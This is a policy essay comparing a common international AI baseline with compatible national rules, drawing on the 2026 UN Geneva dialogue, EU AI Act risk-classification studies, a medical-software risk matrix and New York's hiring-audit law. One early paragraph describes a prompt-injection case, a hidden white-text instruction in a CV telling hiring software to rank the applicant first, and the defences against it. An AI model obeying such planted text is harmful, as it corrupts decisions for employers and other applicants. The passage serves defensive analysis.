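The objection about weak systems defeats a baseline made up only of capability thresholds, but few supporters need to defend one. The AI Act already has separate duties for models and for uses. For the hiring tool, the combination would depend on what the company in A built it on:

| What the tool runs on | Duties on the model's developer | Duties on company A and the employer |
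|---|---|---|
| A frontier model above the threshold | Tests for dangerous abilities, security, incident reports and documentation | Bias tests, logs, human oversight and complaints |
| A smaller general-purpose model | Mainly documentation | The same |
| Company A's own scoring formula | None, as there is no general-purpose model | The same |

The applicants get the same protection in all three cases, because the harm to them doesn't depend on how capable the software is. The extra duties on the frontier developer protect others, such as companies whose systems its models might attack.

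Some problems need both sets of duties. Suppose a candidate hides an instruction in her CV, in white text, for the software to rank her first. The model's developer can test how readily its model follows instructions hidden in documents, and a fix would help every customer. Company A can strip out invisible text and try the tool on doctored CVs. The employer's recruiter might notice that the top candidate has none of the required qualifications. But the developer can't do A's fairness tests, because it doesn't know which jobs the tool will rank people for or how A turns the model's answers into scores.

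This division works only if information reaches the company that needs it. Under the EU code, a model developer must give companies that build on its model the necessary documentation within 14 days of a request, unless it has a valid reason for delay. A would have to tell the developer when it found a fault in the model. A baseline that included both kinds of duty would need a rule for exchanging this information, or each company could blame the other when the tool went wrong.

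## The case for compatible national rules instead of a common baseline

A high-risk baseline, universal duties and capability rules would all commit countries to requiring at least some of the same safeguards. Advocates of compatible national rules think this is unnecessary or unwise. They would limit cooperation to making each country's paperwork and test results usable in other countries.

At the July 2026 session in Geneva, a facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, compared national AI rules to electricity systems. Countries use different plugs and voltages, but travellers' laptops still work because engineers have developed adapters and common standards. The facilitator called harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", according to the United Nations transcript.

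People reach this position for different reasons. Some governments want to protect their right to make their own rules, the US government fears that international rules would hold back its AI industry, and other officials doubt that so many countries could agree on anything useful.

### Sovereignty and development

Brazil's delegate, Eugênio Garcia, told the session that countries must not confuse interoperability with regulatory uniformity. He wanted national frameworks to work together while each state remained free to choose its own. He still supported independent audits, safeguards against discrimination and final human control over decisions about jobs and credit. A baseline would let Brazil set stricter rules than other countries, so his objection applies mainly to an agreement that also prescribes how countries regulate, such as by requiring EU-style risk tiers.

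Pakistan's delegate was more suspicious, saying that a small number of states and companies set the standards for trustworthy AI, and that interoperability must not let "the rules of a few become binding on the many". The delegate added that a nation "cannot trust what it cannot assess". Suppose the employer in country C receives a report from country A showing that the hiring tool treats men and women alike. If A's testers used only English CVs and nobody in C can repeat the test in the local language, C has to accept the result without checking it.

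Pakistan proposed developing safety norms at the UN, with all countries taking part as equals. Its complaint is therefore about who writes common rules, and a baseline negotiated that way might satisfy Pakistan.

Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister, said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. She attributed the figure to the preliminary assessment by the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members reported to the Geneva meeting. If all 118 are UN members, they make up 61% of the membership. She didn't explain what counts as meaningful engagement, so the figure is better evidence of a broad pattern than of any one country's absence. Practical obstacles contribute. Geetha Raju of India's Center for Responsible AI couldn't get a visa in time for the Geneva session, and a colleague had to speak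 for her.

Governments also have priorities other than safety. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no AI inspectors may want help training some before it commits to inspections.

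But poorer countries also suffer when every country writes its own rules. A member of the scientific panel told the session that developing countries are hurt most by fragmentation, because they rely on systems that they can't inspect or adapt. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that countries with less capacity may have to follow a dominant framework that doesn't suit them or risk losing trade and investment. Small countries may therefore be unable to use their legal freedom to write their own rules.

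### The US position

The US government has consistently opposed international AI rules since 2025. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The UN launched its Global Dialogue the next day, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes.

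In February 2026, Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest account of the reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that policies focused on safety and speculative risks restrict competition, protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He feared that AI's promise could go unrealised for decades, as he said nuclear power's had. He also said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people.

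Kratsios accepted some regulation, saying that rules for particular uses and sectors, built on existing frameworks, would give companies the certainty they need to adopt AI. That is fairly close to the idea behind a high-risk baseline, except that each country would choose which uses to regulate and what duties to impose. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents.

Kratsios used the speech partly to promote a US programme for exporting American AI, and said that more than three quarters of the billion people on leading American platforms were outside the United States. The US government has a commercial interest in foreign rules that are lenient towards American products, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong. Pakistan's worry about unverifiable safety claims would also apply to a country that bought an American system and ran it under its own law.

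The US position leaves some room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the government was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats. Later that month he hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him urging governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement along these lines, according to Tanner and colleagues. Costa Rica and the EU joined Pax Silica as a result of the summit, so governments evidently don't see membership as a reason to give up on common rules.

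In September 2026 the US government repeated its objections at the UN. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He saw no reason to pause AI development or limit it through new global structures, and said countries should decide for themselves how to understand and use the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

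The main weakness of this position is that some dangers cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical newsletter article, points out that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that somebody abroad started with AI's help. National rules that share only a format would not help much either if the country where the pandemic started had no rule against the dangerous work.

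American AI companies don't all share their government's view. The day after Trump's speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a co-founder of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Altman said that democratic control of AI would require international cooperation (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Neither proposal covers hiring tools, so the companies could want common rules for frontier models and still prefer national rules for everything else.

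### What business groups want

The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies around the world, objects instead to rules that differ. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) says separate national or regional technical requirements make business more complex, raise compliance costs and slow the adoption of AI.

The chamber expects governments to keep passing different laws, so it wants them to rely on the same technical standards. Country A and country C could each write their own law on hiring tools and both accept ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, as evidence that a provider manages its risks. The chamber suggests governments could treat compliance with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement. It also wants them to cite international standards when they buy AI. It worries that the EU's standards for the AI Act will overlap with the international ones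 but differ slightly.

This argument supports compatible rules over unconnected ones, but not over a common baseline. A company that dislikes meeting 30 different testing rules should welcome a single minimum, as long as most countries don't add much to it. A management standard also can't replace a minimum level of protection. A provider could have an orderly process for assessing risks and still decide that a large gap between men's and women's scores was acceptable.

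Industry-led standards can spread very quickly. In Geneva, a co-founder of an AI company said the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to other software, went from an announcement to the worldwide standard in about 18 months because it solved a problem for developers. But its designers left out the right controls on what an AI system is authorised to do and had to add them later. Companies adopted the protocol because they needed it, and they have less reason to adopt a complaint route for the candidate in 240th place, who isn't their customer.

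### The difficulty of agreeing on one set of rules

Australia's delegate argued in Geneva, on practical grounds, that a one-size-fits-all approach would not be effective because countries face different risks and have different priorities, regulations and levels of digital development. The delegate wanted shared principles that each country could apply flexibly, and preferred to build on existing work. Australia is open to some common rules, though. In the same speech, the delegate praised ISO's standards for offering "a common baseline", and two months later Australia called for common standards on frontier models by signing the Call for Control.

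The adviser from the UAE's foreign ministry who had warned of a lowest common denominator also said it had been hard to align the rules on research across government, industry and universities in the UAE, even though all three shared a national interest. She expected the same task to be much harder with more than 190 countries. She suggested "selective and deliberate compatibility" for the components that matter most to most countries.

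### Costa Rica's "minimal viable interoperability"

Bogantes Zamora proposed a list of such components, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". She wanted countries to make progress on the first five before the second UN Dialogue in May 2027, while preparing for the sixth. The hiring tool example shows what each component would involve.

- *Shared terms.* Regulators in A and C would agree on what words such as "incident" and "transparency" mean. A glossary is only a start. After Infosys failed to match different rulebooks with AI, Syed Ahmed concluded that somebody has to go two or three steps below each term and match the individual controls, such as a log or an explanation.
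- *Comparable risk classes.* A and C could put hiring tools in different tiers, but each would publish its classes in a form the other could look up. C's regulator would then know that A's "medium" tier, for instance, requires a notice but no test.
- *Consistent documentation.* The provider would describe the tool's purpose, data, test results and known faults under the same headings everywhere. C's regulator would know where to find the results for women or older applicants.
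- *Compatible incident reports.* Each report would give the same basic facts, such as the version of the software and the harm it caused. If the tool marked down parents in C, regulators elsewhere could check whether employers in their countries used the same version. The UAE adviser said that no guaranteed route for such lessons exists at present.
- *Multilingual evaluation.* Testers would use methods that work across languages. For example, they could translate the same 200 CVs into Spanish and Portuguese and check that the scores stayed about the same.
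- *Mutual recognition.* C would eventually accept A's tests, audits and certificates. Bogantes Zamora asked only for "pathways" towards this.

The item on languages deals with part of Pakistan's complaint. Bogantes Zamora said that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data. A researcher from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, said the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had already tested for this. Countries used common methods to test models in different languages and compared the results, which gave them more evidence than any of them could have produced alone. Countries that take part in such tests also learn how to carry out later checks.

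Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that countries could achieve the measures on Costa Rica's list by 2027 despite geopolitical tension, because they are technical and "not overtly political". That seems plausible for incident forms and document headings. Risk classes are more political, but countries need only explain their own, which is much easier than agreeing on one set. The think tank accepts that the measures can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. It expects mainly other countries to benefit, since they could use common "translation keys" to connect their rules.

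### Japan's mapping of two frameworks

Japan has begun to make such a key. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the Geneva session that Japan was comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework for advanced AI with a framework from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Singapore is a particularly close partner in the work.

In a comparison like this, officials take a requirement from one text and check whether the other has an equivalent, a partial match or nothing. If both texts require developers to report serious incidents, a company may be able to prepare one report for both. A company that already complies with one text can also see what the other adds, such as outside testing.

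Iida said the comparison showed some gaps but many more similarities, and that social and cultural differences explained most of the gaps. He gave no numbers and no example of a gap, so it is hard to judge how much work a company would save. He thought other countries and regions could compare their frameworks in the same way.

Comparing two laws would be harder. The Hiroshima code is voluntary, so a company that relies on an imperfect match doesn't break any law. But if officials matched South Korea's AI Basic Act with the EU's AI Act, a Korean provider would want to know whether its records would satisfy a European regulator who can fine it, and a finding that the two laws are mostly similar wouldn't tell it that.

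### Compatible paperwork and weak protection

Critics can support everything on Costa Rica's list and still say that it guarantees no level of protection. Suppose A's law requires no test for bias, and the provider honestly writes "none" under "bias tests" in the common document. C's regulator can easily find and understand the entry, but the tool may still mark down every woman who applies. A company could also move to A for its weaker rules and still produce compatible paperwork.

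The comparison with electricity has the same problem. A simple travel adapter changes the shape of the plug but not the voltage. A laptop usually works abroad because the manufacturer designed its charger for a wide range of voltages, while a hairdryer made for 110 volts may burn out on 230. In her closing remarks in Geneva, Finlay called interoperability "necessary but not sufficient" for safety and security.

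Advocates can reply that the word "none" is useful. C's regulator can block the tool, the employer can buy a competitor's, and voters in C can decide how much testing they want. Without a common format, they might not have known the test was missing. Countries can also start this work without waiting years for a treaty to take effect.

The reply is convincing if C has an official who reads the information and a law that lets someone act on it. In a country with neither, nothing happens when the provider writes "none". Many of the countries that most want to protect their freedom to regulate also have too few regulators, so compatible paperwork would help them least until they built up their own capacity.

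Even a country with good regulators needs to know that the documents are accurate. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the session that national weather services have exchanged data for more than 150 years and that they build trust by checking forecasts against the weather that follows. Hiring tools rarely get such a check. The employer never sees how the candidate ranked 240th would have done the job, so a bad ranking can go unnoticed unless somebody has a duty to test for it.

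Mutual recognition is the hardest item to achieve without a baseline. Country C would be unwise to accept country A's certificate unless A's test met some minimum, and the two countries would have to agree on that minimum. If a dozen countries made the same agreement about hiring tools, they would in effect have a baseline for those tools.

### What a baseline would need from Costa Rica's list

A country that prefers a baseline would still need most of the list:

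| Item | Would a baseline need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Yes | Countries can't agree to require "testing" until they agree on what counts as a test |
| Comparable risk classes | Yes, if duties depend on risk | A few duties on every AI system would not need them |
| Consistent documentation | Largely | Each country could require its own documents, but foreign regulators would struggle to use them |
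| Compatible incident reports | Yes, if countries want to learn from each other's incidents | A national duty to report would not be enough |
| Multilingual evaluation | Yes, if the baseline includes testing | A test on English CVs is weak evidence about Spanish ones |
| Mutual recognition | No | Countries can share a minimum and still insist on their own inspections |

A high-risk baseline that included testing and shared incident reports would therefore use five of the six items. Supporters of a baseline are already asking for some of them. At the Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua. Bogantes Zamora seems to see no conflict between her list and a common baseline, since she and Finlay proposed their common reference baseline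 two months after she presented the list.

The list leaves out the minimum itself, meaning which tests a provider must run, what result is good enough and what happens if the tool fails. A and C could agree on a glossary and an incident form while still arguing about whether A should require a bias test.

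## Can AI uses be ranked by risk in the same way everywhere?

Countries can have compatible national rules if they can explain their risk classes to each other, but a baseline scaled to risk requires them to put the same uses in the same tiers. If regulators in A and C put the same hiring tool in different tiers, its provider might have to run a full set of tests in one country and file only a short notice in the other. Nobody has yet shown that regulators can agree on tiers for AI in general. Medical regulators have agreed on a ranking for one kind of software, but it leaves out part of what risk usually means.

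### Harm per use and total harm

A simple formula for risk is:

expected harm = probability of harm per use × severity of the harm × number of uses

The AI Act defines risk using only the probability and severity of harm, but how often each system is used can reverse a risk ranking. This example uses invented figures and treats every serious harm as equally severe.

| Use | Chance of serious harm per use | Uses per year | Expected serious harms per year |
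|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Answering questions as a general chatbot | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

The hiring tool is 1,000 times as likely as the chatbot to cause serious harm each time it is used, but the chatbot causes 100 times as much harm in total. Tiers based on harm per use would put the hiring tool near the top and the chatbot near the bottom, while tiers based on total harm would reverse that order. If tiers were based on total harm, a product could also move up a tier just because more people used it.

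Total harm also depends on which users a regulator counts. In a country with 1% of the chatbot's users, the expected number of serious harms is 10 a year. A regulator there could place the chatbot in a different tier from a regulator in a country with half the users, even if both applied the same formula. A baseline would have to specify whether countries count uses worldwide, at home or per head of population.

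*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* traces part of the problem to the word "probability". One interaction may be very unlikely to cause harm, while it is almost certain that some interaction will cause harm this year. The paper gives the example of social media, where each post might affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects can build up. The AI Act doesn't specify which probability to use, and the paper reports finding no method for calculating risk in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines.

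The formula leaves out several other things that matter:

- *Reversibility.* A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but nobody can undo a death.
- *Who bears the harm.* Ten wrong rejections could fall on ten unconnected people or on ten parents returning to work. The employer gets the benefit of faster hiring in both cases, while the applicants bear the cost.
- *What would have happened otherwise.* Human recruiters also reject good candidates, so some of the ten harms might have occurred without the software.

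A regulator could include these by adding weights, for example by counting an irreversible harm five times, but countries would then have to agree on the weights.

### Rare harms and harms without a price

The chatbot's 1-in-a-million figure would be very hard to establish. Suppose the provider tests the chatbot 10,000 times and sees no serious harm. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a year, that rate would allow up to 300,000 serious harms. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the provider would need about 3 million tests with no serious harm.

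Regulators can also draw different conclusions from the same test. One might record the probability of harm as zero because no harm occurred, while a more cautious one might use the upper limit of 3 in 10,000. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that the first approach rewards a provider for collecting little data, since unobserved harms count as zero. It recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would at least make the disagreement visible.

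Severity is even harder to measure, because many harms have no natural unit. The Commission said in 2021 that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes do put a monetary value on them, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country. But that award gives little guidance on how to value the harm from a biased ranking of job applicants, let alone damage to an election.

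Regulators can avoid putting a price on harms by sorting them into grades such as low, medium and high. But once they combine these grades with probability, the ranking can depend on the number they assign to each grade. Suppose one use has high severity and low probability, and another has medium severity and medium probability. If regulators score low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, the first use gets 3 × 1 = 3 and the second gets 2 × 2 = 4, so the second ranks as riskier. If they score severity as 1, 10 and 100 instead, because they think a grave harm is far worse than a moderate one, the first gets 100 × 1 = 100 and the second gets 10 × 2 = 20, so the first ranks as riskier.

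Regulators could also consider severity first and estimate probability only for uses that could do grave harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues that the AI Act implicitly works this way. For example, the Act bans most police use of live face recognition in public places without considering how likely it is to harm any particular person. Considering severity first saves effort and avoids dismissing a catastrophe because it is unlikely. But regulators who do so may never examine a product that does a little harm to a great many people, which they would examine early if they started with probability. Both approaches fit the legal definition of risk as a "combination" of probability and severity.

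### How consistently people and models classify systems

If the rules list uses, regulators can skip most of these calculations and only have to decide whether a system's use is on the list. Several studies have tried to classify systems this way under the AI Act and found the boundaries hard to apply.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues had experts in computer science and law classify German AI systems under the first draft of the Act. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of the systems, but it was often unclear whether a provision applied. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) examined more than 100 systems under the drafts of the time, looking at software that companies use internally, and found 40% of them unclassifiable.

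The uncertainty varied by business area. In accounting and finance, the risk level of seven of the ten systems was unclear. In human resources, only one of ten was unclear and the other nine were high-risk, while in marketing and sales 13 of 14 were low-risk. Some of the doubts were about definitions, such as whether to use the European or the national meaning of "critical infrastructure". Others were about how a system fits into a larger one, such as whether an AI is still a safety component if a backup would prevent any accident when the AI fails.

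The study is mainly of historical interest now, because lawmakers have changed the legal text and the Commission's draft guidelines answer some of the study's questions, such as whether a company's own money-laundering checks count as law enforcement.

The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* is a newer and larger study that uses the final Act, though it was finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. It classified 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest product, but could not place 69 of them. Of the other 559, 142 were high-risk (25.4%), 147 had only transparency duties (26.3%) and 270 were low-risk (48.3%). The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The comparison is loose, because start-ups' products are not typical of all AI applications and the study did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

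The start-up study shows that small details can change a system's risk tier. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it also uses data on the characteristics of individual employees. Maintenance software might be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. Public product descriptions often omit such details, which is one reason the researchers couldn't classify every company.

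Five AI models first classified each case by majority vote, and their label matched the final human label in 501 of 559 cases (89.6%). This overstates how well people and models agree, because the two human reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the reviewers changed the models' high-risk label to low-risk. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed, which would have been more useful for judging a baseline.

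*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a multinational company who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the Act. Researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside inspection, because the answer depends on 20 separate laws. Some people in the observed group considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong answer on prohibited practices. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves.

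These participants were not regulators, and each classified a different system, so the study measures how hard it is to classify a system rather than whether people would classify the same system the same way. That difficulty still matters for a baseline, because most AI laws rely on the provider to make the first classification.

The lower tiers may be the hardest to reproduce. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) had AI models sort invented scenarios into the Act's tiers. The models did better on prohibited and high-risk systems than on other classes, which the paper attributes to the Act describing those systems explicitly and giving too little detail on the rest. Countries that wanted to extend a baseline to moderate-risk uses would have even less guidance, since most laws have no such tier.

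### Disagreement between laws

All of these studies test a single law, but regulators in different countries also start from different categories. The UAE adviser told the Geneva session that no two regulators mean the same thing by high-risk AI. She said the EU defines its tiers largely by use, the US approach is mostly voluntary and differs by sector, and other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that one model could be high-risk in one country, lightly regulated in another and subject to a state filing in a third.

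Her remark is a useful warning, but it exaggerates the disagreement over the most serious uses. The EU, South Korea and Brazil's Senate all treat hiring software as a serious use. They differ mainly on borderline cases, such as whether a tool still belongs in the top risk class when a person makes the final decision.

Infosys's failed attempt to use AI to match rulebooks shows how they can use the same word for different things. Syed Ahmed said any model can roughly match three standards. Such a match would equate "transparency" in ISO's standard, where it means explanations, with "transparency" in the AI Act, where it means logs. Ahmed wanted the UN meeting to invest in a more detailed map, which AI tools could then use.

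This is one company's account, without error rates or the name of the model. Newer models might do the matching more accurately, but regulators would still have to decide whether a log is an acceptable substitute for an explanation. Risk tiers pose the same problem, because a translation table could pair country A's "high" with country C's "high" even if A requires an outside inspection and C lets providers inspect themselves.

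### When a system changes after its classification

Even if two regulators agree on a risk tier, they need to know which system it applies to. Providers often update AI systems, customers adapt them, and the same software can do different jobs in different places.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) separates two versions of this problem: whether a system is still the same after it changes, and whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same, so that test results for one also apply to the other.

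Ferrario illustrates the first with software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of a respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month. It also adds new fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment. The provider has also licensed the software to 12 healthcare institutions, and what the first hospital learns may not apply to the others.

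The AI Act requires a provider to assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. This gives providers a reason to list expected updates in advance. Applying the rule still requires judgement, because people can disagree about whether a month of retraining was part of the plan.

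For the second version, Ferrario imagines an airport authority buying face-recognition systems A and B from the same vendor. They use the same models and are equally accurate, but A is faster and costs more. Officials think the two are the same product for border control, but the vendor disagrees. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for deciding whether they are the same and mostly leaves the question to other laws and technical standards.

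Under Ferrario's proposed test, two systems are the same if they perform the same function, have the same list of requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements to the same degree. The triage software would probably fail, because the new fairness rules changed its requirements. Systems A and B could pass or fail depending on whether speed was one of the requirements.

The test makes disputes easier to follow, but it is strict. If the hiring tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% after an update, it would count as a new system unless the provider had specified how much variation was acceptable. Ferrario presents the test as a conceptual aid and hasn't tried it with regulators. For an international baseline, the test's most useful implication is that a classification should name the software version, purpose and setting. Otherwise, A's regulator could classify the March version,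 which summarises CVs, while C's classified the June version, which ranks them, and each could think the other had made a mistake.

### The matrix for medical software

Regulators have agreed on a ranking in medicine. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a matrix for medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The matrix has four categories, from I, with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, with the greatest. It covers software that does a medical job by itself, such as an app that analyses scans, but not software that controls a physical device.

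| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The rows describe how much is at stake for the patient. In a critical situation, an accurate or quick decision is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or similar harm. A serious condition is often curable and usually less urgent, and a non-serious one progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment. The columns describe how much the software's output influences care. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon after. Software that drives care helps choose the next test or treatment, while software that informs care provides background.

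Software that reads brain scans to decide how to treat a stroke is in category IV. A program that plans radiation treatment for a tumour is in category III, because it aids treatment in a critical situation. One that helps a doctor diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings is in category I. If the manufacturer says the software is suitable for several conditions, the highest category applies. The manufacturer must also reconsider the category if a change it makes to the software alters the description of its use.

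APACMed (2025), a trade association for medical technology companies in Asia and the Pacific, reports that many countries adopt or adapt the forum's frameworks in their national policies. This is the best evidence that regulators can share a risk ranking for software.

Agreement was easier in medicine because the regulators were all mainly concerned with patients' health, and doctors in different countries largely agree that a stroke is more urgent than a mild headache. The regulators also shared a definition of a medical device and had long experience of classifying such devices. Countries have less common ground on hiring.

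The forum also limited its task. Its matrix ranks uses by severity first and leaves out the probability of an error and the number of patients, which are the hardest things to measure. An app with 100 users therefore gets the same category as one with 10 million. No country had to change its law either, since the 2014 document says that the matrix is not a regulatory classification and doesn't imply that national rules will converge.

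Some cases remain debatable even with a matrix this simple. The forum puts software that uses sound to treat tinnitus (ringing in the ears) in category III, as treatment for a serious condition. But the forum also describes the treatment as minor, and its definition of a non-serious condition includes needing only minor treatment. A regulator could therefore reasonably choose category II.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) returns to the subject and finds no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests that assessors assume the failure happens, setting its probability to 1, and concentrate on how bad the result would be, estimating other probabilities where possible. The document doesn't prescribe one correct category for each device, because authorities have different philosophies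 and legal duties. It also treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different settings, which is close to Ferrario's view.

Negotiators could try a similar matrix for decisions about people, with the seriousness of the decision in the rows and the weight of the software's advice in the columns. But regulators might put the hiring tool in different columns. One who trusts the recruiter to review the ranking might say that the tool only informs the decision, while another who notices that nobody opens the file of the candidate ranked 240th might say that the tool makes the decision. South Korea and the EU already disagree about how much a recruiter's review should count, so their regulators would first have to agree whether the matrix needs the columns at all.

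### A blind test for regulators

Governments could find out how much regulators disagree by having several regulators classify the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The 2023 appliedAI study suggested a small version of this, in which the EU institutions would classify the study's unclear cases and see whether different people agreed.

An international version might use 200 descriptions of AI systems and regulators from five countries. Each regulator would appoint two teams that don't consult each other. The teams would classify every system first under their own national law and then under the draft baseline. They could answer "cannot tell" if they named the missing fact. Some systems would appear both before and after an update, to test whether regulators agree on when an update creates a new system.

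The organisers would need to correct for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An 85% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two teams each label 25% of the systems high-risk and 75% lower-risk. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the cases. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

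Having two teams per country would help explain any disagreement. If teams from the same agency disagreed as often as teams from different countries, the categories would be unclear, and better definitions or examples might help. If teams from the same agency agreed with each other but not with teams from other countries, the cause would more likely be a difference in law or values, which negotiators would have to settle separately for each use. Frequent "cannot tell" answers would suggest that providers need to supply more information.

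Some of the cases could come from the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which lists 641 AI systems and their classifications under the AI Act. The institute warns that its examples are mostly industrial, lean towards Germany and the rest of the EU, and sometimes lack detail, so the organisers would have to add cases from other regions and from fields such as welfare, policing and companion chatbots. They would also have to reword the existing descriptions so that teams couldn't look up the published answers.

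Governments should set the pass mark before they see the results. For example, they might include a use in the first version of the baseline only if at least nine of the ten teams gave it the same tier. If some uses passed, such as hiring tools, and others failed, such as shop chatbots, countries could start with the uses that passed and rewrite the categories for the rest before testing them again.

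## Do required safeguards reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Putting hiring tools in the same tier everywhere would help applicants only if the duties in that tier work. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and researchers have run several experiments on whether people correct biased recommendations. The results suggest that audit and human oversight requirements work poorly as lawmakers usually write them, but also suggest how to write better requirements.

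### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a case under other discrimination laws.

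The first large check on compliance was *Null Compliance* (2024), in which 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, so two employers could use the same software and only one might need an audit. Others might not use such a tool at all. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit report is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

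Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. This may be why nearly all the published ratios it found were above 0.8. The study concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination.

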